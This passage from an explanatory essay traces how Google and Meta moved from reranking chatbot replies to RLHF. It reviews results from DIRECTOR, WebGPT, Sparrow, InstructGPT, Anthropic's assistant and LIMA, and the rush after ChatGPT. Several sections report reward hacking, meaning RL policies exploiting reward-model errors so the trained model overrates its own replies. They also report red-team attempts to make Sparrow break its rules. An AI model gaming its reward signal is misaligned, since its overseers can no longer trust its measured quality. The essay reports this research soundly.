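| Reranking | 36.1% | 53.7% |
| Fine-tuning on top-ranked replies | 36.4% | not reported |
| DIRECTOR | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| DIRECTOR plus detailed corrections | 47.0% | 59.1% |

DIRECTOR beat the other two ways of using yes-or-no labels, though by small margins. Fine-tuning on top-ranked replies beat reranking by only 0.3 percentage points, which is too little to separate them. On an automatic measure of word overlap with reference replies, fine-tuning scored 14.2 on the main test set, below both reranking (15.8) and the original chatbot (14.7). The researchers had criticised reranking for leaving the generator unchanged, but they got no clear benefit from changing it in this way. The largest gains came when workers corrected a search query, picked out the relevant search result or suggested a better reply.

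Arora and colleagues had found a bigger advantage for DIRECTOR on safety. They gave a 400-million-parameter version of BlenderBot toxic prompts from Wikipedia comments, which it often answered with toxic replies. An independent classifier judged 60.7% of its replies safe. Reranking raised this to 74.6% and DIRECTOR to 90.3%. The argument about candidates predicts this gap, because a chatbot that mimics a toxic user may generate only toxic replies for the reranker to choose from. DIRECTOR scored only 77.5% when the language model's own parameters were frozen. Much of its advantage therefore seems to have depended on changing the model, although freezing the model also limited how much the classifier could learn.

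None of this tested the kind of RLHF that Meta later used for Llama 2-Chat. The workers rated replies one at a time, so the classifier was not trained on comparisons. Reward-based learning also could not make bad replies less probable, as PPO can. The chatbots had about 3 billion parameters, and their classifier was far smaller than the reward models of 2023. In August 2022, Meta's own results favoured guided decoding and detailed corrections, but they did not include a test of PPO.

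### Reranking against reinforcement learning

Other laboratories had already compared reranking with reinforcement learning, and the first results favoured reranking. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web and write answers with references. They collected about 21,500 comparisons and trained a reward model on most of them, then used it for best-of-64 reranking and for reinforcement learning with PPO. People preferred the best-of-64 answers to the supervised model's answers 68% of the time, but preferred the PPO model's answers only 58% of the time.

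Nakano and colleagues offered several explanations for why reranking outperformed reinforcement learning in WebGPT. With 64 attempts, the system could visit many more websites and judge afterward what it had found. Reinforcement learning also needs careful tuning, and may have exploited errors in a reward model trained mostly on answers from other kinds of model. Combining the two methods added little to reranking alone, so OpenAI left reinforcement learning out of its main WebGPT models, although it did help when less computing power was available for each answer. Arora and colleagues at Meta cited WebGPT as evidence that reranking could outperform reinforcement learning.

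DeepMind, which had the same parent company as Google, ran similar tests. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes GopherCite, which answers questions and quotes a web page as evidence. DeepMind followed it in September 2022 with Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web and had to follow 23 rules, such as not giving financial advice. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) describes two reward models for Sparrow, one trained on people's preferences between replies and the other on their judgements of whether Sparrow had broken a rule.

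To rerank, Sparrow generated four replies without searching and four based on search results. It scored each by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how much people would like the reply and one for how likely it was to follow the rules. For reinforcement learning, DeepMind used the A2C algorithm instead of PPO. The table shows how often raters found answers both plausible and supported by the evidence.

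| Test | Supervised, no reranking | Reinforcement learning, no reranking | Supervised, reranked | Reinforcement learning, reranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GopherCite, short factual questions | 50.4% | 60.9% | 80.0% | 74.8% |
| GopherCite, requests for explanations | 36.4% | 46.3% | 57.9% | 66.9% |
| Sparrow, conversations | 57% | 68%* | 76% | 78% |

*Sparrow chose between two replies here, one with a search and one without.

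Reinforcement learning improved the first answer by about ten points in every row, which supports the claim that it makes the model itself better. Reranking the supervised model's answers produced a larger gain each time, but it required generating 8 to 64 candidates per answer. Adding reinforcement learning to reranking helped on requests for explanations, made little difference for Sparrow, and may have made answers to short questions worse. The GopherCite tests used only 115 and 121 questions, with margins of error of about six to eight points, so the smaller differences in those tests could be due to chance.

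DeepMind had raters compare Sparrow's replies with those of two simpler chatbots and try to make Sparrow break its rules. Raters preferred reranked replies, whether the underlying model had been trained or only prompted. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both reduced rule-breaking. The version with reinforcement learning and reranking did best overall, and broke the targeted rule in 8% of the conversations in which people tried to make it do so. Glaese and colleagues concluded that reranking and reinforcement learning complement each other, since reranking takes a lot of computation when the chatbot answers, while reinforcement learning does so only in training.

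Changing the model also had side effects. On questions about people where the right answer was "I don't know", Sparrow's average bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.10 after reinforcement learning, on a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means always stereotyped. Glaese and colleagues thought this was largely because the model had become less likely to say it didn't know.

Anthropic's results were more favourable to RLHF. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported that reranking kept improving replies as the number of candidates grew, up to 64. But a single reply from an RLHF model seemed about as good as, or better than, the best of 64 from a model without RLHF. The paper called this comparison very rough because the models came from different stages of the project.

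By the end of 2022, published experiments had not shown that RLHF reliably gave better answers than reranking with a reward model. They gave much stronger evidence that RLHF improved a model's first reply, which matters most to a company that can't afford to generate dozens of replies to each prompt. Most of these experiments used reward models trained on comparisons, so they don't show how LaMDA's reranking with yes-or-no classifiers would have compared with RLHF.

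### Trusting the reward model too much

Both methods can fail if the reward model is wrong. The more candidates a reranker scores, the more likely it is to find one that the reward model overrates, and reinforcement learning can train a chatbot to write such replies all the time. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (October 2022). Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between replies, optimised a chatbot against the smaller models, and checked the results with the large one.

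The large model's scores rose and then fell, while the small models' scores kept rising. Random error in the reward models' scores explains part of the problem. Suppose a score equals a reply's true quality plus random error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. A reply that scores 2 points above average is then typically only 1 point better than average. Errors of this kind shrink the gains but can't turn them into losses, so the reward models must also have had other faults.

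To compare the methods, Gao and colleagues measured how far each had moved the chatbot from its starting point, using the same KL measure that engineers use for the KL penalty. For best-of-n they used the formula

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For 16 candidates, the result is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), so the replies users see are typically about six times as probable as they would be without reranking. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) notes that researchers have since shown this formula to be an upper bound. For example, if a chatbot wrote the same reply 16 times, reranking would change nothing and the true distance would be zero.

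The analysis by Sessa and colleagues implies that best-of-n can make a reply at most n times as probable. With 16 candidates, a 0.5% chance of a good reply can therefore rise to at most 8%. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. A reranker would need about 2.7 million candidates to match the millionfold change (13.8 nats) in the earlier Llama 2-Chat example.

Moving further doesn't necessarily mean improving more. Gao and colleagues found that the true score R followed a different curve for each method:

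- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL distance, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. In both formulas, α sets the early gains and β determines how soon they turn into losses. Reinforcement learning had to move the chatbot much further than best-of-n did to get the same improvement, and moved it much further before the true score began to fall.

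The methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them by the small reward model's score instead. At first, reinforcement learning produced less real improvement for the same score, but it later reached a higher peak than best-of-n. This is the best evidence from 2022 that training could get more out of a reward model than choosing among candidates, but it comes from simulated preferences and a chatbot with only 1.2 billion parameters. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls the study the closest experimental forerunner of its own work, but notes that Gao and colleagues found no clear law for how the results depend on the number of comparisons.

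In these experiments, the KL penalty raised the small model's score at a given distance but did not improve the true score. It had much the same effect as stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

### Later evidence on best-of-n

Research since 2023 has made best-of-n look stronger in theory than its critics suggested. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) studied how often people would prefer the selected reply to one from the original model. They proved that best-of-n is optimal by this measure if the reward model usually ranks pairs correctly and engineers choose n well. Huang and colleagues had earlier called it suboptimal, but they measured the average true reward, which engineers can rarely observe. The proof covers only methods that draw replies from a fixed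 model and score them, so it doesn't show that best-of-n beats RLHF. Sriraman and Block also confirmed that too many candidates can worsen the results, and proposed a variant that avoids this.

A reward model that works well for reranking may work poorly for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every reply correctly is always the best choice for best-of-n, but can do worse in RLHF than a less accurate one. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. If a reward model ranked 16 replies perfectly but scored them all between 0.500 and 0.501, a reranker would still pick the best reply, but the scores would give PPO very little training signal.

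*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) reports that the expected win rate of best-of-n on a summarisation task rose from 62.9% with one candidate to 73.5% with 64. That was close to the score of a Llama 3 model trained with DPO, the method that Meta adopted after PPO. The result depends on a strong judge to choose among the candidates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review from a statistical perspective, warns that choosing the top-scoring reply can make results worse if the reward model is flawed.

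### Lost variety

Reranking works best when the candidates differ, and RLHF tends to make them more alike. Nakano and colleagues gave this as one reason why reinforcement learning added so little to reranking in WebGPT. If a chatbot writes nearly the same reply 16 times, choosing among the 16 is little better than taking the first, and the formula for independent attempts no longer applies.

Later studies have found the same tendency. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF*, Xu and Zubiaga (2025) found that versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with PPO gave answers that were better but also longer, more repetitive and less varied in wording and meaning. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the variety of replies fell continuously during training. The method in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning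 from Human Feedback* (2025) reduced this loss of variety by rewarding less predictable word choices, while keeping quality about the same as with ordinary RLHF.

Reinforcement learning may not be the main cause of the loss of variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares pre-trained models with fully trained ones and with models that went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning. A model rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of its original variety on average, and one rewarded for its code kept 88%. The fully trained models were even less varied, but their summaries of two sets of news articles were much better, with win rates of 83% to 95%, compared with 26% to 48% for the pre-trained models. A company that shows each user a single reply would probably accept less variety in return for better replies.

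### Teaching a model to imitate best-of-n

Sessa and colleagues designed BOND to train a chatbot so that its first reply resembles the best of N candidates, giving similar quality without generating N replies each time. Part of the training imitates winning replies, and part uses reinforcement learning to favour replies that beat most of the others. In tests on Gemma, Google's family of open models, BOND earned higher rewards than standard reinforcement learning for the same amount of drift from the original model.

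The mathematics behind BOND shows that, ignoring ties, best-of-N gives the same result as RLHF with a KL penalty of weight 1/(N − 1), if the reward is the logarithm of the share of the original model's replies that a reply beats. For 16 candidates, the weight is 1/15. A reply that beats nearly all the others has a reward close to 0, one that beats half of them has a reward of −0.69, and one that beats only 1% has a reward of −4.6. The method therefore does more to avoid terrible replies than to find brilliant ones.

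Training can also repeat the process. If a chatbot learns to write replies as good as the better of two, and then learns from the better of each two new replies, its single replies should match the best of four from the original model. After four rounds they should match the best of 16, and after eight the best of 256. With a perfect judge and perfect imitation, eight rounds would raise the share of good replies from 0.5% to 72%. This is the strongest argument for changing the model, although real judges make mistakes, which repeated training can amplify. Meta's successive rounds of rejection sampling for Llama 2-Chat worked in much the same way.

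A related method, BoNBoN, trains a model on both the best and the worst of n replies. According to *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (2026), it removes the need to generate extra candidates for every answer. Companies still generate them when the answer is worth the extra computing power. Nathan Lambert writes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use techniques related to best-of-n.

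## The view that published results persuaded both companies

By the end of April 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a detailed account of large gains from training language models with RLHF. These results may have persuaded Google and Meta to use RLHF too. Researchers at Meta had cited both papers by August 2022. But neither company switched its main chat model to RLHF until 2023, and each published results suggesting that supervised fine-tuning might be enough.

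### InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to do what its users asked. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote replies to some prompts and ranked the models' replies to others. Most of the prompts came from customers trying earlier versions on OpenAI's website. The researchers used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for PPO. The contractors ranked four to nine replies per prompt, so the 33,000 prompts would have yielded about 200,000 to 1.2 million pairwise comparisons.

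PPO made the model worse at some standard language tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced the damage by mixing ordinary pre-training into the reinforcement learning, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. The table shows how often people preferred the largest InstructGPT to other models built on the same 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The margins of error are two to four percentage points.

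| Compared with | InstructGPT preferred |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 without fine-tuning | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a prompt that encourages it to follow instructions | 71% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the contractors' replies | 73% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79% |

Google would have learned little from the win over plain GPT-3, since LaMDA had also comfortably beaten its own pre-trained model. The third row is more informative because that model had been trained on the same contractors' replies, so its defeat shows what the rankings and PPO added to supervised fine-tuning.

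InstructGPT also suggested that RLHF could reduce computing costs. People preferred the replies of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of plain GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. A company planning to offer a free chatbot to millions of people would have noticed that result. Google later launched Bard on a small version of LaMDA to save computing power.

*Introducing FLAN* (2021) describes Google's own approach, instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning a model on many language tasks phrased as instructions to improve it at language tasks in general. T0 was a similar project by other researchers. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of the FLAN and T0 collections and kept the versions that their reward model scored highest.

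Ouyang and colleagues gave two reasons for InstructGPT's lead over the versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN and T0. First, public datasets favour tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and question answering. These tasks made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Second, the prompts in these datasets lacked variety. A company could fix both problems without RLHF by choosing different examples. OpenAI's supervised model had beaten the FLAN version by about 70 to 30 and the T0 version by 73 to 27, although Ouyang and colleagues described the two as only "slightly worse". A researcher at Google could reasonably have concluded that FLAN needed better prompts.

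These tests favored InstructGPT, because the prompts came from the same source as its training data. To check for this, the researchers also tried prompts that customers had written for ordinary GPT-3, and asked contractors who had produced none of the training data to judge the outputs. InstructGPT still beat GPT-3 by similar margins.

The results on safety were weaker. On tasks that required sticking to a given text, InstructGPT's output included made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but did not significantly improve on two tests of bias. During training, the contractors put helpfulness to the user ahead of avoiding harm. Only 8.4% of the prompts were for chat. The paper was little help to Google's LaMDA team, which had written a long list of safety objectives for a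 chatbot.

### Anthropic's assistant

Anthropic's April 2022 paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied RLHF to a chatbot. Crowd workers talked to models with up to 52 billion parameters and saw two replies at every turn. In some conversations they asked for help and chose the better reply. In others they tried to provoke the model, for example by asking it to plan a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply to draw out more bad behaviour as the conversation continued.

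A reward model trained on only one of these two kinds of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. For example, a model that always scores the more obliging reply higher will do so even when that reply is a plan for a robbery. Training on a mixture of both kinds solved most of this problem, and larger models handled the mixture better. The finished chatbot was helpful and far harder to provoke into harmful replies than one trained for helpfulness alone.

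Companies might have feared that RLHF would make a model less capable. Anthropic's small models did lose ability on standard tests, but the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on questions without worked examples and did as well as before on questions with them. RLHF also improved Anthropic's coding models. These results were useful to Google and Meta, whose largest chatbots had 137 and 175 billion parameters.

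Anthropic also hired professional writers to compose good replies, and crowd workers preferred the chatbot's replies about 57% of the time. The researchers warned against reading much into this figure. In another experiment, they split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one of the two models to train a chatbot. The reward models gave similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training increasingly overrated the chatbot, so the paper promoted RLHF but also showed how it could go wrong.

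The paper names LaMDA and InstructGPT as the work most similar to its own. It says that for LaMDA, Google had used supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning, had collected ratings of single replies instead of comparisons, and had not explored whether training weakened the model's other abilities. The paper presents these as differences rather than mistakes, and says that LaMDA's use of outside information went further than Anthropic's methods. It also prints the Anthropic chatbot's replies to prompts from the LaMDA paper, showing the middle one of 17 as ranked by a reward model. Readers could use these samples to compare the two chatbots' styles, but the samples are not a measurement.

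### Results without RLHF

In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, Google published much stronger results for its own approach. According to The Decoder's *Fine-tuning with instructions*, Google's researchers extended FLAN to 1,836 tasks and applied it to models ranging from 80 million to 540 billion parameters. The largest was Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM. Human testers rated it more usable than plain PaLM nearly 80% of the time, in areas such as creativity and complex reasoning. It also scored 75.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, a record at the time.

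"Nearly 80%" is close to the result for InstructGPT, which people had preferred to GPT-3 85% of the time. The models, prompts and testers were different, so comparing the two figures can't establish which method was better. Still, Google had its own method with a large effect, and it needed no reward model or reinforcement learning. Most of the gain came from the first 282 tasks, and increasing the number to 1,836 added little. Google's researchers could have taken that as a sign that instruction tuning needed few tasks to work, or that it had little room left to improve.

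Meta's later evidence went further. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 examples, with no reward model. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories, wrote 200 themselves and took 50 from an existing collection. They argued that a model gains almost all its knowledge in pre-training, and that fine-tuning mainly shapes the style of its answers. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough for fine-tuning.

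Crowd workers compared LIMA's replies with those of several chatbots on 300 prompts, and could say that neither reply was significantly better.

| Compared with | How its developer trained it | LIMA's reply as good or better |
|---|---|---|
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI) | RLHF | 65% |
| Bard (Google), April 2023 | RLHF, at least in part | 58% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | 46% |
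| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | RLHF | 43% |

These percentages count every tie in LIMA's favour. Bard's reply was better 42% of the time, and Zhou and colleagues write that people typically preferred Bard, so LIMA must have won fewer than 42% of the comparisons outright, and more than 16% must have been ties. DaVinci003 is the only RLHF model in the table that LIMA beat, and it was built on an older pre-trained model. If LLaMA was simply a better starting point, we could learn little about RLHF from the result.

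LIMA was also much less safe than a public chatbot needs to be. Its training data had 13 examples of refusing or partly refusing a harmful request. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worst when the malice was implicit. The small-data approach worked better for longer conversations. LIMA could hold them without having seen any in fine-tuning, and adding 30 hand-made conversations to its training data greatly improved its performance.

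*LIMA* appeared in May 2023, too late to decide Meta's method for Llama 2-Chat. Meta collected 14 weekly batches of comparisons before it released the model in July, so it must have started by April. The Llama 2 team may have seen *LIMA*'s results before publication, though, since Puxin Xu and Yuning Mao worked on both projects. The team agreed with *LIMA* about the value of a few good examples, but then collected 1.4 million comparisons, which *LIMA*'s argument would suggest they hardly needed.

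### Who cited what

In its August 2022 paper on BlenderBot 3, Meta AI cited InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant as evidence that fine-tuning greatly improves large language models. It cited LaMDA and the first BlenderBot for the same point, so it evidently was not singling out RLHF. The researchers copied one technique from InstructGPT, mixing pre-training data into the fine-tuning. Among several ways to collect feedback, they also mentioned asking people to rank replies, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done.

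They disagreed with the reliance on paid workers. They argued that such data would never be plentiful enough and might not reflect what real users wanted, and they hoped to learn from the public instead. For safety, they moved away from changing the model. BlenderBot 2 had learned to flag its own unsafe replies, but BlenderBot 3 went back to a separate classifier because Meta's tests suggested that this was safer and just as engaging.

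Meta also tested BlenderBot 3 against a model it called InstructGPT, on questions about recent news. Judges found BlenderBot 3's answer more current in 82% of pairs and more specific in 76%, as expected, since it could search the web. The two models were rated equally truthful and interesting, and InstructGPT's answer was judged more sensible in 57% of pairs. These figures gave Meta no obvious reason to think its approach was far behind.

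But OpenAI had not used reinforcement learning on that model, text-davinci-002. *Update to mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's later statement that it trained the model with supervised fine-tuning on human-written replies and on the model's own replies that people had rated 7 out of 7. Meta probably didn't know this. When OpenAI announced that InstructGPT models had become the default for its business customers, it described the method behind them as RLHF.

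The test compared BlenderBot 3 with a model made by supervised fine-tuning on highly rated replies, although it appeared to be a comparison with RLHF. Google had done something similar when it used LaMDA's classifiers to select training data, but OpenAI had human raters pick the replies. OpenAI had published the best-known results for RLHF, yet it was still selling a model trained on ratings of single replies.

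The Llama 2 paper has the clearest statement from either company of what its researchers believed at the start. Touvron and colleagues recalled that many of them had preferred supervised examples, which offer a "denser signal". A written reply of 234 tokens gives the model 234 predictions to learn from, whereas a comparison gives the reward model one choice. Reinforcement learning had a reputation for instability and seemed to many language researchers "a somewhat shadowy field". Llama 2 followed a model Meta released in February 2023, so the team almost certainly knew about InstructGPT by then, but its results had not persuaded many of them. By their own account, they changed their minds because reinforcement learning worked so well on Llama 2-Chat.

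InstructGPT may have mattered more to whoever decided to try RLHF than to the sceptics. Touvron and colleagues credit it with showing that instruction tuning and RLHF together can help with problems of accuracy, toxicity and helpfulness that a bigger model alone would not solve. But they say this in their review of earlier work and don't give it as a reason for Meta's choice.

The training itself shows Meta's reliance on other laboratories much more clearly. The basic loss for its reward models follows OpenAI's. While still collecting its own comparisons, Meta began training the reward models on public data from Anthropic, OpenAI and others, about 1.5 million comparisons in all, most of them from Stack Exchange. It later kept some of this data in the mixture, including all 43,966 of Anthropic's comparisons about harm. For supervised fine-tuning, it began with the public instruction data from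 Google's Flan-PaLM project. Expertise also came with people such as Sharan Narang, who was the second-named author of Google's PaLM paper and is also an author of Llama 2. Published work made RLHF far easier for Meta to try, whether or not it was the reason Meta tried it.

Other researchers read the same literature differently. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), a study based on BlenderBot's public conversations, came out in the same month as Llama 2-Chat. It used a classifier trained on signals in those conversations to rerank 20 candidate replies. The paper justifies this choice on the grounds that reranking had performed about as well as reinforcement learning in machine translation and in learning from comparisons, though it takes more computation per answer. Eight months after ChatGPT's release, a researcher could still conclude from the published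 evidence that the two methods were about equal in quality.

There is less evidence that published results persuaded Google. In the Bard overview's section on human feedback, Manyika and Hsiao credited Google's own early work on FLAN. FLAN is a good precedent for the supervised half of Bard's training, but it involved no reward model, so it can't explain why Google added one. By the end of 2023 Google was citing competitors more openly, and its Gemini paper acknowledged both Llama 2 and Anthropic, but Google had adopted RLHF long before then. Its sister company DeepMind had used the method for Sparrow in September 2022, so Google's chatbot team could have learned about it from colleagues rather than from publications.

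### The missing comparison

None of these studies compared Google's earlier method with the one it adopted. The two methods differ in the kind of human judgement they collect and in how engineers use it. The table sorts the best-known systems of the period by these two differences.

| Human judgements | Used to choose among replies | Used for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | LaMDA | Sparrow (judgements of whether it broke a rule) |
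| Comparisons | WebGPT, GopherCite, Sparrow | InstructGPT, Anthropic's assistant, Llama 2-Chat |

Google moved from LaMDA's method, in the top left cell of the table, to InstructGPT's, in the bottom right. To measure the effect of that move, researchers would have to build a version with each method, starting from the same pre-trained model and spending the same amount on human judgements. They would also need to test the methods in the other two cells to tell whether an improvement came from the comparisons or from the reinforcement learning. Because LaMDA's method uses more computing power per answer, they would have to report results both for a single reply and for equal computing power per answer.

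Ouyang and colleagues did not compare InstructGPT with a reranked model, so their 73% win over supervised fine-tuning does not show how much of the gap a good reranker would have closed. The nearest direct test was DeepMind's GopherCite, which fell entirely within the bottom row of the table. Reranking helped more than reinforcement learning in that test, but the GopherCite paper, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, also reports diminishing gains from extra candidates. On requests for explanations, more candidates made the reinforcement-learning model's answers less plausible. A Google researcher who took GopherCite as the best guide might well have decided to improve LaMDA's reranker.

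Two OpenAI models allow a rougher comparison. On 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT, OpenAI released text-davinci-003, which it had trained with PPO against a reward model. Its predecessor was the model trained on replies rated 7 out of 7. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* compared the two on several tasks. Scale had an interest in a good result because it had supplied human feedback for the new model.

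The results were mixed. With four worked examples in the prompt, the older model classified 91.6% of 250 Yelp reviews correctly and the newer model 87.2%. Without examples, the newer model scored more than 30% higher than the older one. It was also much better at writing rhyming poems and followed a requested metre more closely. Its summaries were about 65% longer, and when Scale asked for one sentence, the newer model wrote 42 words on average, compared with 23 for the older model.

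Chatbot users rarely supply worked examples, so the gain without them mattered most for Google and Meta. But OpenAI may have changed the training data or the underlying model between the two versions, and Scale could not separate the effects of any such changes from the effect of PPO. A better-controlled test published after July 2023 would help show which method works better, but it could not have influenced either company's decision.

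### Public rankings of chatbots

Public rankings might seem to fill the gap. The best known, Chatbot Arena, opened in May 2023. Visitors type a prompt, see replies from two unnamed chatbots and vote for one of them, and only then learn which chatbots they were. In 2023 the site turned the votes into Elo ratings, a system invented for chess. If one chatbot's rating is d points above another's, it should win a share of their contests equal to

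1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

It should therefore win 64% of the time with a 100-point lead and 76% of the time with a 200-point lead.

This is a fair way to find out which chatbot people like, and it uses far more varied prompts than a laboratory would think of. But a high rating for GPT-4 doesn't show how much RLHF contributed to it, because visitors vote on whole products. Besides the method of fine-tuning, chatbots differ in model size, training text, hidden instructions, access to search, how often they refuse and how long their answers are.

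When Meta removed ChatGPT's hidden instructions, Llama 2-Chat's win rate against it rose by eight percentage points, although nobody had retrained either chatbot. Readers of a public ranking could easily mistake a gap of that size between two chatbots for the effect of a better training method.

Chatbot Arena also opened too late to have persuaded either company to adopt RLHF. By then, Google had already described RLHF in Bard and Meta was already collecting comparisons. The companies could use later rankings to see how their chatbots were doing, but Bard's score would have reflected the combined effect of PaLM 2, its fine-tuning and Bard's choice among several drafts.

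## The view that ChatGPT and competition forced the change

By April 2023 ChatGPT had more than 100 million monthly users, and Fortune (2023) called the AI race existential for Google because chatbots could make its search engine irrelevant. On one view, this competition led Google and Meta to adopt RLHF, the method OpenAI had used, because they needed to match ChatGPT quickly.

People who hold this view may mean that competition made Google and Meta launch chatbots, determined when they launched them, or made them choose RLHF. A company can launch a chatbot quickly whatever method it used to train it, so evidence about launches and their dates isn't enough to explain why the two companies chose RLHF.

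### Google's caution before ChatGPT

Google had a chatbot, Meena, years before ChatGPT and repeatedly decided against a general release. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report from March 2023, traces Meena to a side project that Daniel De Freitas began while working on YouTube. The Meena team asked to release it, if only in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the project until 2020. Some employees were worried by the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users provoked it into supporting Adolf Hitler.

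Noam Shazeer joined the project, and the team renamed it LaMDA. He had helped invent the Transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models. From 2020 Shazeer and De Freitas tried to get LaMDA into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. The Assistant team experimented with it, but in May 2021 Google showed the public only two prerecorded conversations, in which LaMDA played Pluto and a paper aeroplane. Pichai asked De Freitas and Shazeer to stay but did not promise a release. They left in late 2021 and founded Character, a company whose chatbots role-play as figures such as Socrates.

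Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022. Blake Lemoine, then a Google engineer, said Google dropped the idea after his claim that LaMDA was sentient caused controversy within the company. That August, Google let small groups of users try LaMDA in an app called AI Test Kitchen, but only in a few restricted demonstrations.

Google had far more to lose than OpenAI. Search advertising brought in most of its parent company's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022, and executives feared that a chatbot's mistakes could hurt Google's reputation and its advertising business. A Google spokesman told the Journal that there was a big gap between a research prototype and a product that people could safely use every day.

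This caution may help explain why Google relied on filtering. A company worried mainly about a few terrible replies will value a system that blocks them, even if the system does little to make ordinary replies more useful. This explanation is inferred from Google's priorities, and the LaMDA researchers did not give it themselves. Caution also limited what Google could learn from users, whereas OpenAI had trained InstructGPT largely on its customers' requests.

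De Freitas and Shazeer, two of the people who had done most to build LaMDA, had left Google by the time the LaMDA paper appeared in January 2022. They were running another chatbot company when Google turned LaMDA into Bard. Their absence may have made it easier for others to change the training, but this is speculation.

### The rush to launch Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within about three weeks, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Pichai had moved several teams onto AI prototypes and products ahead of a conference expected in May, according to 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT*. SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022) said the company feared that people might eventually use ChatGPT instead of Google Search. Pichai later said he had not used the phrase "code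 red" himself, but did not deny that someone had, according to Fortune (2023).

Bloomberg's sources later said that Google had to put generative AI within months into all its main services with more than a billion users, as The Decoder recounted. Wired, which interviewed more than 50 current and former employees, reported that Google gave a team 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT. Quartz quoted Bard's head, Sissie Hsiao, as wanting "quality over speed, but fast". These were orders about products and deadlines, and the teams could have followed them with any training method.

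Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's release and a day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. In a demonstration, Bard wrongly said that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Fortune blamed the mistake for a $100 billion fall in Google's market value. Microsoft's preview of the new Bing contained factual errors too.

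Google explained the timing of Bard's release by telling the Journal that it often reassessed the conditions for releasing products and that, with so much excitement about chatbots, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. By this account, public interest had changed how good a chatbot had to be before Google would let outsiders use it.

Before Bard opened to the public in March, some employees who had tried it called it a "pathological liar", said its advice could end in disaster, and asked Google not to launch it, according to PhoneArena's account of a Bloomberg report. Google replied that ethics remained a top priority and that it had put safety checks in place. The employees' objections make it hard to believe that Google released Bard because RLHF had finally made a chatbot safe enough. Google had held back LaMDA for years over safety, then released a chatbot built on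 a smaller LaMDA despite warnings from its own staff. Its changed competitive position explains this much better than any improvement in the model.

Pressure on Google continued after the launch. Samsung was reportedly considering replacing Google with Bing as the default search engine on its phones, which put a contract worth $3 billion a year at risk, according to Fortune. On 20 April 2023 Google announced it would merge Google Brain, Shazeer's former research unit, with DeepMind. The merger brought the developers of Sparrow into the same organisation as many of Google's other language researchers. Google had probably started using RLHF for Bard by then, so the merger is more likely to have influenced Gemini's training.

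### BlenderBot 3 and Galactica

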